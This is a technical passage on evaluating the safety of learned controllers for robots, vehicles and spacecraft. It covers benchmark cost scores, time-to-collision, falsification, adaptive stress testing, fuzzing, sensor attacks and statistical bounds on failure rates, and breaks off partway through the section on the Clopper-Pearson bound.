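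Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium to succeed Safety Gym, partly because Safety Gym relied on a software component that was no longer supported. They added new robots, speed limits, tasks that use only camera images, and tasks in which several policies each control part of one body. They also added a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball. In one version of this task, the cost is 1 whenever a joint in the forefinger bends more than 10 degrees in either direction, which is half its normal range.

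In the published figures for the speed tasks, four of the 48 combinations of constrained algorithm and task exceeded the cost limit, the worst at 2.38 times the limit, although the paper states that all the constrained algorithms met it. The navigation tasks were much harder, and more than half of the 160 combinations exceeded the limit. Some of the policies with low costs were useless. For example, when a simulated racing car had to push a box, one algorithm had a cost of zero but a negative reward.

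These scores omit several things that matter for a real machine:

- **Severity.** A light touch and a high-speed crash both cost 1 per step. A robot that leans on a pillar for ten steps costs more than one that hits it hard and bounces off.
- **Harms without a cost.** The easier goal task in Safety Gym has a vase on the floor, but hitting it costs nothing.
- **Rare disasters.** The main score is an average, and Ji and colleagues used only ten rounds of evaluation.
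- **People and hardware.** Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully include constraints for working with people, and that results may not transfer to complex real-world applications.

A limit of 25 unsafe steps would make no sense for collisions with pedestrians. *SB-TRPO* (2025) addresses this by setting the limit to 0 on the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reporting a safety probability beside the reward. It picks out the best results only from methods with a safety probability of at least 50 per cent. A car or drone with a safety probability near 50 per cent would be unusable. The benchmarks are useful for comparing training algorithms, but a good score is weak evidence that a particular machine is safe.

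### Distance, time and control effort

Evaluators of a physical machine can measure danger in metres and seconds. Minimum separation is the smallest distance between the machine and any obstacle during an episode. The robustness degree of the separation requirement is the minimum separation minus the required distance.

Distance alone does not show how urgent a situation is. Time to collision is the time left before two objects meet if both keep their present speeds. For a car following another in the same lane,

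time to collision = g / (v₁ − v₂), if v₁ > v₂

where g is the gap between the cars, v₁ the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. With a gap of 30 m and speeds of 25 and 15 m/s, the time is 30/10 = 3 seconds. A gap of 5 m leaves 10 seconds if the cars are closing at 0.5 m/s, but only half a second if they are closing at 10 m/s. Time to collision has its own blind spot. If both cars drive at 30 m/s with 1 m between them, the gap is not closing and the formula gives no warning, although the rear car could not react if the front one braked. Evaluators should therefore use both measures.

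Control engineers have long used another set of measures for how well a controller reaches and holds a target, such as a height or temperature. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, define them as follows, where u is the control signal:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Overshoot | How far the output goes past the target, in per cent |
| Settling time | Time until the output stays within 2 per cent of its final value |
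| Control effort | ∫ \|u\| dt, the total size of the control signal over time |
| Control roughness | ∫ \|du/dt\| dt, the total change in the control signal |
| Gain margin | How far the loop's amplification can increase before it becomes unstable |

Overshoot and the roughness of the control signal are mainly measures of performance, but both can affect safety. A drone that aims for a height of 1 m and peaks at 1.3 m has an overshoot of 30 per cent. This may not matter in an open field, but the drone would hit a ceiling at 1.2 m. A rough control signal wears out actuators and can excite vibrations that the designers left out of their model.

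Evaluators also have to decide which episodes to include. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) describes a comparison in which a conventional optimiser used less fuel in its successful trials but succeeded less often. Averaging fuel over successes alone can make a controller that fails the difficult missions look more fuel-efficient than it is, because the average leaves those missions out.

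### Violations in training and after deployment

A controller can breach limits both during training and in use. Ray and colleagues measure breaches during training with the cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. In their tasks, a rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025 means that the average training episode met the limit. They concede that the measure can mislead. Training that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can have the same cost rate as steady training, and averaging over a long run can hide a dangerous start.

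Violations during training matter greatly when a robot learns on real hardware near people, or when its policy keeps adapting in use. If the policy is trained entirely in a simulator and then frozen, these violations harm nobody and predict the finished controller's performance poorly. Agyei and colleagues counted the training episodes in which a simulated underwater vehicle became unstable, and found an average of about 106 with the DDPG algorithm and 3,972 with TD-MPC2. Yet the finished TD-MPC2 controllers had an average overshoot of 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for DDPG. For a frozen policy, an evaluator should therefore rely on fresh episodes run after training.

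### Spacecraft docking

*Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) compares a learned policy with a conventional controller on a task with many safety limits. A small refuelling spacecraft must approach and dock with a client spacecraft. The simulator models movement and rotation in all directions and runs thousands of approaches in parallel.

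The task has seventeen operational limits, based on European Space Agency guidelines for close approaches, the vehicles' interfaces and their resource budgets. For example, the spacecraft must stay inside a cone with a half-angle of 30 degrees, and its maximum closing speed depends on its distance from the client. During training, a breach could end the episode, with a probability that depended on the breach's size. Arora and colleagues phased in this rule over the first half of training while they tightened the conditions for a successful capture.

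The comparison controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. It followed a planned approach path.

| | Learned policy | Linear-quadratic regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes ending in capture | 78.7 ± 21.1% | 100% |
| Breaches of limits | One third of the regulator's overall rate | On 33.1% of steps |

The learned policy commits fewer violations but completes the task less often, so the choice depends on how serious a missed capture is compared with a violation. If the spacecraft drifts safely away after a failed approach, the operator can try again, and the learned policy may be preferable. If it collides, a failure in about one episode in five is disastrous. The success rate also has a very wide range of ±21.1 percentage points, from 57.6 to 99.8 per cent.

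The lower violation rate is still high. If both rates count steps, the learned policy breaches a limit on about 11 per cent of them. Combining seventeen limits in one rate also hides which ones the spacecraft breaks, and going slightly too fast far from the client is much less serious than going too fast at contact. The learned controller is a single network with no monitor, so no other component would intervene when it broke a limit.

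The regulator was also a weak baseline for safety. As Arora and colleagues explain, its quadratic cost cannot express the limits that the regulator breached. The cost rises smoothly with the error and has no threshold at which behaviour becomes unacceptable. Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few moments ahead and can include such limits directly, would have been a stronger comparison. The results show that training with explicit limits can reduce breaches compared with a controller that has no information about those limits, but not that reinforcement learning is safer than conventional control in general.

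### Four learned controllers and a classical baseline

Agyei and colleagues compared four reinforcement-learning algorithms with a linear-quadratic regulator that uses an integral term to remove steady-state error. DDPG, TD3 and PPO learn without a model of the plant, while TD-MPC2 learns a model and uses it to plan. All four received the negative of the regulator's cost function as their reward, so every controller had the same objective.

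The plants were a chemical reactor whose output first moves the wrong way, two masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle that has to hold a heading, and a 27-gram drone that has to reach a series of heights. The drone test ran both in simulation and on hardware. Each cell gives the overshoot in per cent, followed by the settling time in seconds:

| Plant | Regulator | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
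|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 0.0 / 7.7 | 0.0 / 6.1 | 0.1 / 3.3 | 12.6 / 5.5 | 34.5 / 8.1 |
| Two masses | 11.2 / 5.7 | 2.6 / 10.7 | 0.3 / 7.9 | 8.8 / 7.7 | 6.4 / 8.3 |
| Underwater vehicle | 5.5 / 6.6 | 10.1 / 4.5 | 8.6 / 2.8 | 9.9 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 3.5 |
| Drone, simulated | 17.0 / 4.9 | 33.2 / 2.9 | 37.5 / 2.6 | 49.9 / 4.1 | 42.6 / 3.3 |
| Drone, hardware | 30.0 / 3.6 | 28.7 / 3.5 | 21.7 / 3.0 | 24.4 / 4.3 | 22.9 / 4.0 |

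No controller was best in every case. TD3 settled fastest on every plant except the two masses, where the regulator was faster. The regulator had the lowest overshoot on the simulated drone but the highest on the real one, so simulated overshoot would have been a poor guide to choosing a controller for the real drone.

Control effort was also mixed. The regulator used the least on the reactor, 39.9 compared with 41.7 to 44.4 for the learned controllers, but the most on the two masses, 15.2 compared with 4.5 to 6.8. Agyei and colleagues conclude that TD3 had the smoothest control signals. This is true for the two masses, where its roughness was 10.9 and the regulator's was 45.9, but not for the underwater vehicle, where TD3 had the roughest signal, 65.5 compared with the regulator's 10.0.

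The largest difference was in gain margin. On the two masses, the regulator's margin was 21.15 decibels, so the loop's amplification could increase about elevenfold before the system became unstable. The learned controllers had margins of 1.43 to 2.85 decibels, or increases of only 18 to 39 per cent. A motor somewhat stronger than its model could therefore make the system unstable. Gain margin comes from the theory of linear systems, so for a neural network it describes at best the behaviour near one operating point.

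The learned controllers did better than the regulator in a harder test of the underwater vehicle. Agyei and colleagues required a larger turn so that the rudder reached its limits, and added a disturbance, sensor noise and actuator dynamics that the designers had left out of the model. The regulator produced growing oscillations. All four learned controllers stayed stable, but they overshot by 20 to 58 per cent and took 18 to 25 seconds to settle.

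The regulator failed partly because of windup, in which the integral term keeps growing while the actuator is at its limit and cannot respond. It lacked any of the standard remedies for windup, so Agyei and colleagues do not claim that the learned controllers would outperform methods designed for robustness. They also gave the regulator the same weights on every plant instead of tuning it for each, so some of its slow responses may reflect poor tuning.

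The learned controllers, by contrast, had an advantage because Agyei and colleagues trained each one five times and reported the run with the highest reward. On the underwater vehicle, TD3's reported settling time was 2.8 seconds, compared with a five-run average of 3.5. Selecting by reward did not always help, since TD-MPC2's chosen run had an overshoot of 3.9 per cent, about twice its five-run average.

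Agyei and colleagues conclude that, on standard tasks of this kind, the learned controllers do not significantly outperform simple feedback with an integral term. This conclusion fits their results, but their advice on safety is less well supported. They recommend PPO for "safety-critical applications requiring predictable behaviour", yet they acknowledge that they did not address safety, and none of their measures counts breaches of a safety limit. On the simulated drone, PPO had the largest overshoot of the five controllers.

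## Searching for situations in which the controller fails

A controller can perform well in a thousand test episodes only because none of them contained the conditions in which it fails. Evaluators therefore also search for failures, using programs that choose each new test based on the results of earlier ones.

### Describing a scenario in numbers

Such a program needs every scenario as a list of numbers. For the delivery vehicle, the coordinates of its starting point, its destination, the obstacle and the eight unsafe zones give 22 numbers. Inputs that change over time are harder to list, because a pedal could be in a different position at every instant. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes the throttle of a simulated automatic car by seven values and the brake by three, spread evenly over 50 seconds, and joins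 the values with a smooth curve. Each scenario is then a list of ten numbers.

This description limits which failures a search can find. Throttle values eight seconds apart cannot represent a driver who pumps the pedal every second, so the search would never find a failure caused by pumping.

The car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. In ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for testing and verification tools, ten runs of random testing, with up to 1,500 simulations each, never violated this requirement. The car barely exceeds the limit even when the throttle stays fully open and the brake stays off, and random scenarios rarely come close to that. If a violation needs five of the ten numbers to lie in the most extreme 5 per cent of their ranges, the chance of drawing one at random is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

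### Falsification

Falsification replaces random choice with optimisation. The basic algorithm, as Song and colleagues set it out, is a loop:

1. Choose a scenario, at random to begin with.
2. Simulate the closed loop and record the trajectory.
3. Compute the robustness degree of the requirement.
4. If the degree is negative, stop and report the scenario as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, pass the scenario and its degree to an optimiser, which proposes a new scenario that it expects to have a lower degree.
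6. Repeat until the budget of simulations runs out.

For the car, the robustness degree is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show two scenarios with the brake off. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a degree of about +0.42, so the car passes. Full throttle at all seven points gives 120.2 and a degree of −0.21, which is a violation.

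Most falsifiers treat the plant and controller as a black box, so they don't need the plant's equations or the policy's weights. A common optimiser is CMA-ES, which draws a batch of scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those with the lowest robustness degrees, and shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour similar scenarios.

The optimiser can get stuck. The robustness degree is built from minimums and maximums, so it has kinks and many local low points as the scenario varies, and an optimiser may settle in one that is still positive. It may also reach a plateau, where it has no slope to follow. For example, some requirements for the car concern the selected gear, which is a whole number, so small changes to the throttle leave the degree fixed at a value such as 0.5.

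### Learned and conventional controllers in the same search

In 2022, Song and colleagues compared conventional and reinforcement-learning controllers on nine simulated systems from seven industrial domains. Three were driving assistants, and the others were a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, an engine's fuel supply, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each system came with a conventional controller, and the team trained alternatives with several reinforcement-learning algorithms.

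Song and colleagues first ran 100 random input signals through each system. On the strictest safety requirement, the conventional controllers were better than or comparable to the learned ones in seven of the nine systems. The exceptions were the steam condenser and the water tank, where the conventional controllers oscillated and overshot the limit while the learned ones stayed steady. The learned controllers did worst on automatic parking and the wind turbine. Song and colleagues suggest that it is hard to balance many requirements or several control outputs with a single reward function.

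They then applied four falsifiers, with 30 runs per controller and up to 300 simulations per run. The table gives the number of runs that found a violation for eight of the controllers. SOAR is an optimiser that builds a statistical model of the robustness degree and restarts when progress stalls.

| Controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
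| Cruise control, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel supply, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel supply, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, conventional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, learned (TD3) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Steam condenser, conventional | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Steam condenser, learned (PPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every falsifier failed to break at least one controller that another falsifier could break. Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsifiers are not effective enough for learned controllers because they were designed for conventional ones and ignore the structure of neural networks. The table shows that the falsifiers were unreliable, but this was also true on conventional controllers, as the fuel supply results show. Song and colleagues also did not test a falsifier that uses the network's structure, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

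They also tried hybrids that combine a learned and a conventional controller. None of the four falsifiers had found a failure in a learned controller for the reactor. A hybrid that chose between the two controllers at random every second failed in 18 to 30 of the 30 runs, depending on the falsifier, and a hybrid with a purpose-built switching rule failed in 1 to 11. Test results for a learned controller therefore do not carry over to a hybrid that contains it.

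### Newer falsifiers

Falsifiers have improved since then. In the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, for each of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examine, at least one tool found a violation in all ten of its runs. The strongest tool, FReaK, learns an approximate model of the system from a few simulations, works out which trajectories the model can produce, and simulates the most dangerous one. The method in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) also learns a model of the system, and uses optimal control to find inputs that drive the model towards a violation. Searching a learned model saves simulations, but the model can be wrong, so a run of the original system must confirm each violation it predicts.

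Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model as the optimiser. Its prompt contains the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, recent scenarios with their robustness degrees, and when each trajectory came closest to a violation. The language model then proposes the next scenario. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs. The limit was 1,500 simulations per run for FReaK and random testing, and 100 for the language model.

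| Requirement | Random | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, speed limit | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| Car, a gear requirement | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Neural-network controller, NN | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| Neural-network controller, NNβ | 0 | 10 (30.9) | 0 |
| Neural-network controller, NNx | 0 | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) |
| Steam condenser with neural network | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

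The language model ranked first, or tied for first, on 14 of the 21 requirements, and often needed only one simulation. Much of this is due to meaningful names. A smaller language model that saw only numbered inputs took 25.2 simulations on average to make the car exceed the speed limit, and failed in one of ten runs. The average fell to 1.4 when the prompt stated the requirement and named the throttle, brake and speed, since general knowledge of cars is enough to suggest full throttle.

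That knowledge is less useful when the weakness is in a network's weights. The language model succeeded reliably on only one of the four requirements for systems with neural-network controllers. Its smaller budget may explain some of the difference from FReaK, but FReaK averaged fewer than 50 simulations on the other three. FReaK's results are therefore more relevant to learned controllers.

### Adaptive stress testing

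A falsifier usually searches for the lowest robustness degree, which can lead it to violations that hardly matter. For example, an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment will hit almost any vehicle, however good its controller. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead searches for the most likely path to a failure.

Their method needs a probability model of the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of pedestrians. It then treats testing as a Markov decision process of its own, in which the actions are the disturbances and a tester earns the reward by making the controller fail. At each step, the tester chooses a disturbance xₜ in the simulator's state sₜ. A typical reward is

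- log *p*(xₜ | sₜ) at every step, where *p* is the probability density of the disturbance;
- 0 at the end if the episode contains a failure;
- −d at the end if it does not, where d is the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the last two terms as standard. The miss distance guides the search towards failures before it has found any. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure path with the highest total reward is the most likely one.

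Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution and are independent from step to step. One crash needs a single gust of four standard deviations, and another needs three gusts of 1.5 standard deviations each. A gust of z standard deviations lowers the log density by z²/2 compared with average wind, so the single gust lowers it by 8 and the three gusts lower it by 3 × 1.125 = 3.375. The second crash is therefore about 100 times as likely (e^4.625). A falsifier might still report the first if the stronger gust causes a deeper violation.

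The tester is also trained by trial and error. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences and runs more simulations on the promising branches. One version only needs to set the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, so it works even when the tester can't access the simulator's internal state. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaces the tree search with deep reinforcement learning and reports that this finds failures that are more likely to occur, with less computation.

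Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They also compared it with its predecessor, TCAS, by searching for near-collisions that occur with ACAS X but not with TCAS. This comparison can reveal new weaknesses in a replacement system, but it ignores encounters in which both systems fail. More recently, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for ships, where the disturbances include weather loads and other moving vessels.

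The ranking of failures is only as accurate as the probability model. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, but a real gust usually lasts for several steps, so the three moderate gusts in a row in the example above would be even more likely than calculated.

A recorded failure also soon becomes less useful if developers keep retraining the policy. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, point out that a counterexample is a fixed sequence of events, which may not cause a failure if the controller or the starting conditions change. They train other road users to provoke failures by reacting to what the tested vehicle does. Temporal logic rules keep these adversaries' behaviour reasonable, for example by forbidding a lead car to drive backwards on a motorway. Qin and colleagues show that, under stated assumptions,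 such an adversary still finds violations after the tested vehicle's starting position or dynamics change, so an evaluator could reuse it on the next version of a policy.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from software security, where testers feed a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to make it crash. To test a learned controller, a fuzzer keeps a pool of scenarios called seeds, picks one, changes some of its numbers, and runs the controller in the altered scenario. It records any failure and may add promising new scenarios to the pool.

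Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing. Each method had 12 hours per environment, and they repeated every experiment five times. The environments were:

- **MountainCar.** A weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The fuzzers changed only its starting position.
- **BipedalWalker.** A two-legged robot crosses rough ground, described by 15 numbers.
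- **CARLA.** A car drives through a simulated city. The fuzzers changed 63 numbers, which cover the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

The fuzzers differ in how they choose what to try next. MDPFuzz changes seeds quickly with little analysis, and Kang and colleagues used a revised version because a replication study had found that simple rules worked better than MDPFuzz's original guidance. CureFuzz prioritises unfamiliar scenarios, and G-Model generates scenarios with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles earlier ones, and QDFuzz looks for failures that differ in behaviour. The table gives the average number of unique crashes and, for CARLA, the number of clusters of crash trajectories.

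| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | CARLA clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, and random testing came second in the two simpler ones. Speed partly explains these rankings. On BipedalWalker, random testing completed about 445,000 tests in 12 hours, while SeqDivFuzz completed 7,400. Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's lead largely to speed, but on BipedalWalker it ran fewer tests than random testing, about 359,000. It still found more crashes because 3.3 per cent of its tests produced one, compared with 1.8 per cent for random testing.

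CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discarded seeds so readily that they ran out of scenarios before the 12 hours were over. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every repeat, the same as the number of seeds it started with. This suggests that it dropped each seed after one crash, so its total is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the policy has.

On CARLA, each method ran only about 2,000 tests, and some results varied widely between repeats. The standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count was 55 per cent of the average, so five repeats give only a rough estimate of its lead.

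Kang and colleagues count two crashes as unique if they differ in starting scenario or trajectory. Two crashes into the same wall therefore count separately even if the car's starting points were only a centimetre apart. They argue that one crash may result from misjudging the obstacle and the other from reacting too slowly. But nearly every altered scenario that ends in a crash will count as unique by this definition, so 11,945 crashes may reflect only a handful of faults.

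The clusters are meant to correct for this. MDPFuzz found almost twice as many crashes on CARLA as random testing, but its crashes fell into 2.0 clusters, compared with 6.2 for random testing, so most of the extra crashes probably repeated the same few problems. The cluster counts are crude, because the statistic that sets the number of clusters is only defined for two or more. A score of 2.0 is therefore the lowest possible and may mean that there were no clear groups. Varied scenarios also do not guarantee varied failures. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from 8.0 clusters of scenarios but fell into only 2.0 clusters of behaviour, although the study's text credits it with the most varied behaviour.

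"Crash" has a broad meaning here too. On MountainCar, it means the car failed to leave the valley in time, which harms nobody. On CARLA, it covers both collisions and late arrivals. An evaluator who needs the number of safety violations would have to count the collisions separately.

A fuzzer can create impossible scenarios, such as one in which a car starts a metre from a wall at full speed. Checking the 63 numbers that describe a scenario for hidden contradictions is impractical, so Kang and colleagues run a second, independently trained policy on each scenario in which the first policy crashes. They count the crash as a failure only if the second policy completes the task.

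The check removes impossible scenarios, but also possible ones in which both policies fail. If both had learned to brake too late on wet roads, the check would discard wet-road collisions that a careful driver could have avoided. Policies trained in the same simulator may well share such flaws. On CARLA, the second policy fails in 2.5 per cent of random scenarios, and the check does not show which of these are impossible. Evaluators should therefore keep the rejected scenarios and inspect a sample, because weaknesses that both policies share may be the hardest to find by other means.

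Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes that each method had found. After retraining on QDFuzz's crashes, a second QDFuzz search found 41.5 per cent fewer crashes. But MDPFuzz found 30.7 per cent more crashes in the retrained policy than in the original, and the failure rate in ordinary random scenarios rose from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent. A developer who repeated only the QDFuzz search would have seen only the improvement. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes that each of the six methods found.

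They also trained a classifier to recognise an impending fall from 25 steps of observations and actions, with 93 to 100 per cent accuracy. For episodes with a fall, they used the last 25 steps before it, when the robot may already have been toppling, so the result does not show that the classifier could warn of a fall early enough to help.

### The smallest deviation that breaks a requirement

The searches so far mostly vary the situation and leave the machine itself alone. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, vary the system's parameters, such as a vehicle's mass, the friction of the ground, or the strength of its steering. They define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of deviations under which every possible trajectory still satisfies the requirement. Computing this set is intractable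 for a black-box policy, so they look for the smallest deviation that causes a violation:

minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0

Here δ is the list of parameters, δ₀ lists their normal values, and Γ(δ) is the lowest robustness degree of any trajectory under δ. Small deviations should take priority because they are more likely in practice.

An existing falsifier can search for a violation at a small distance by minimising the sum of the distance and the robustness degree, but this sum can favour the wrong violation. A violation with a robustness degree of −0.5 at a distance of 0.4 has a sum of −0.1, while one with a robustness degree of −0.01 at a distance of 0.1 has a sum of 0.09. The falsifier therefore selects the first, although the evaluator wants the second because it is closer.

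Zhang and colleagues search in two layers. The upper layer proposes a deviation, and the lower layer uses an ordinary falsifier to find the worst trajectory under that deviation. They also guide the upper layer with a score for how closely this trajectory resembles the worst one under normal parameters. In one driving task, two deviations had almost the same size and robustness degree, but their similarity scores were 0.900 and 0.995. The lower score suggests that the behaviour has begun to change, so the search continues in that direction.

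The table gives the smallest deviation found to cause a violation across three runs of about 10,000 simulations each. The distances are scaled so that parameters with different units can be combined.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
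| Car between two boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

These numbers are upper limits, since a better search may find a smaller deviation. For the car driving in a circle, the one-layer search would have made the controller look about twice as tolerant as it is. For the lunar lander, the same search found no violation, although a very small deviation was enough to cause one. The hint made the result slightly worse on two systems, so an evaluator should run the search with and without it.

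### False observations and cyberattacks

A policy can also fail when a faulty sensor or an attacker alters the readings it receives, even if the plant is unchanged. In the small example from control engineering, a vehicle's distance from its line follows x₊ = 1.2x + u, and the controller applies u = −0.7 times the measured distance. If an attacker adds a constant b to the measurement, the loop becomes x₊ = 0.5x − 0.7b and settles at x = −1.4b. A false offset of 1 m therefore moves the vehicle 1.4 m off its line, while the measured distance is only −0.4 m.

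Blocking the signal can be worse. Suppose the measurement freezes when the vehicle is 1 m from the line. The controller keeps applying u = −0.7, and the distance goes from 1 to 0.5, −0.1, −0.82 and −1.68 m. The vehicle crosses the line and moves away from it faster and faster, even though the controller is stable when it receives correct measurements.

A tester who has a neural network's weights can calculate the most harmful small error by finding which way to change each reading so that the policy becomes less likely to choose its best action. Kang and colleagues mention one such method, MARLSafe, for teams of learned controllers. They note that such attacks tend to be slow and require access to the network's internals, which a vendor may refuse. Without the weights, the tester can treat the errors as part of the scenario and use a falsifier. Zhang and colleagues include sensor and actuator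 errors among their deviations for this reason.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) compares controllers under simulated cyberattacks. The plant was a simple system whose speed of response varied, and its measurements already suffered from noise, delays and lost messages. The attacks added a growing bias or strong noise to the measurement, or froze it. The learned policy adjusted the settings of a conventional controller instead of commanding the plant directly. That controller was either a PID controller, which reacts to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, or a model predictive controller.

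Garcés and colleagues trained these policies with two algorithms, PPO and DDPG, and four reward functions. The policies were most resilient when they were rewarded for reducing a combination of the current and accumulated error. Those rewarded only for reducing the error at each step trained faster but recovered less well. PPO gave more consistent results than DDPG. Policies that adjusted model predictive control were more resilient than those that adjusted PID control, but they took longer to train.

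"Adaptive capacity", one of the measures of resilience that Garcés and colleagues use, has a flaw. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error after recovery to the mean squared error before the attack, limited to between 0 and 1. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy has a ratio of 1, so it scores 0, the same as one that never recovers. To score high, a controller must track better after the attack than before it. Garcés and colleagues also chose the attacks in advance instead of searching for the most damaging ones, so their ranking could change against an attacker who adapts to the controller.

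### When a search finds nothing

A violation is firm evidence about the simulated system because anyone can rerun the scenario and reproduce it. A search that finds no violation is much harder to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues explain, falsification gives up complete coverage to handle large systems and so generally cannot prove that no failure exists. Ruling out failures requires a proof over whole sets of inputs.

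A search that finds no violation can be misleading, as the learned fuel controller in the study by Song and colleagues shows. Simulated annealing and SOAR found no violation in a combined 60 runs of up to 300 simulations each, so a team using only those two methods might have reported the controller as safe. Nelder-Mead found a violation in every run, after about seven simulations on average.

A guided search also gives little information about the failure rate. Random tests can support an estimate if they sample each scenario as often as it would occur in use, but an optimiser concentrates on unusual ones. The share of guided simulations that end in a violation, whether 0 or 300 out of 10,000, is therefore not an estimate of the probability of failure in use.

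Evaluators can report an unsuccessful search accurately by naming the tool, budget, range of scenarios and simulator, and claiming only that the search found no violation under those conditions. Zhang and colleagues follow this practice on their maps of the parameter space, where they label points with no violation found as not falsified within the budget instead of safe. The lowest robustness degree that the search reached is also worth reporting, because it distinguishes a near miss, such as 0.02 m from a violation, from a result 5 m away. The search could have stopped at either distance because of a plateau or a local minimum.

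Evaluators can also test the search tool by deliberately weakening the controller, for instance by delaying its brake command by half a second, and checking whether the tool finds the resulting failures within the same search budget. If it misses them, the lack of failures found in the original controller is very weak evidence that the controller is safe. Running several tools that work in different ways also helps. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the starting scenarios that led to crashes hardly overlapped between fuzzers, so each fuzzer missed most of what the others found.

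## What repeated trials prove about the failure rate

To measure a controller's failure rate in use, evaluators draw scenarios at random, each as often as it would occur in operation, and count the episodes that fail. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write the rate as

p = E[f(x)]

where x is a randomly drawn scenario, f(x) is 1 if the controller fails in it and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over all scenarios. The evaluator decides what counts as a failure, for example any safety violation. No finite number of episodes reveals p exactly, but the results can rule out high values.

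### When no episode fails

If the episodes are independent, a controller with failure rate p passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, it passes 100 episodes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. A clean record over 100 episodes is therefore weak evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. At a 1 per cent failure rate, the probability of a clean record first falls below 5 per cent at 299 episodes.

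The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

A 95 per cent confidence level means that if an evaluator tests many controllers this way, the bound will be lower than the true failure rate in at most about one case in 20. It does not mean that a particular controller has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. The difference matters when a developer can submit another version after a failure. If 20 versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

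### When some episodes fail

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this reasoning to k failures in n episodes. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of δ, where δ is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence:

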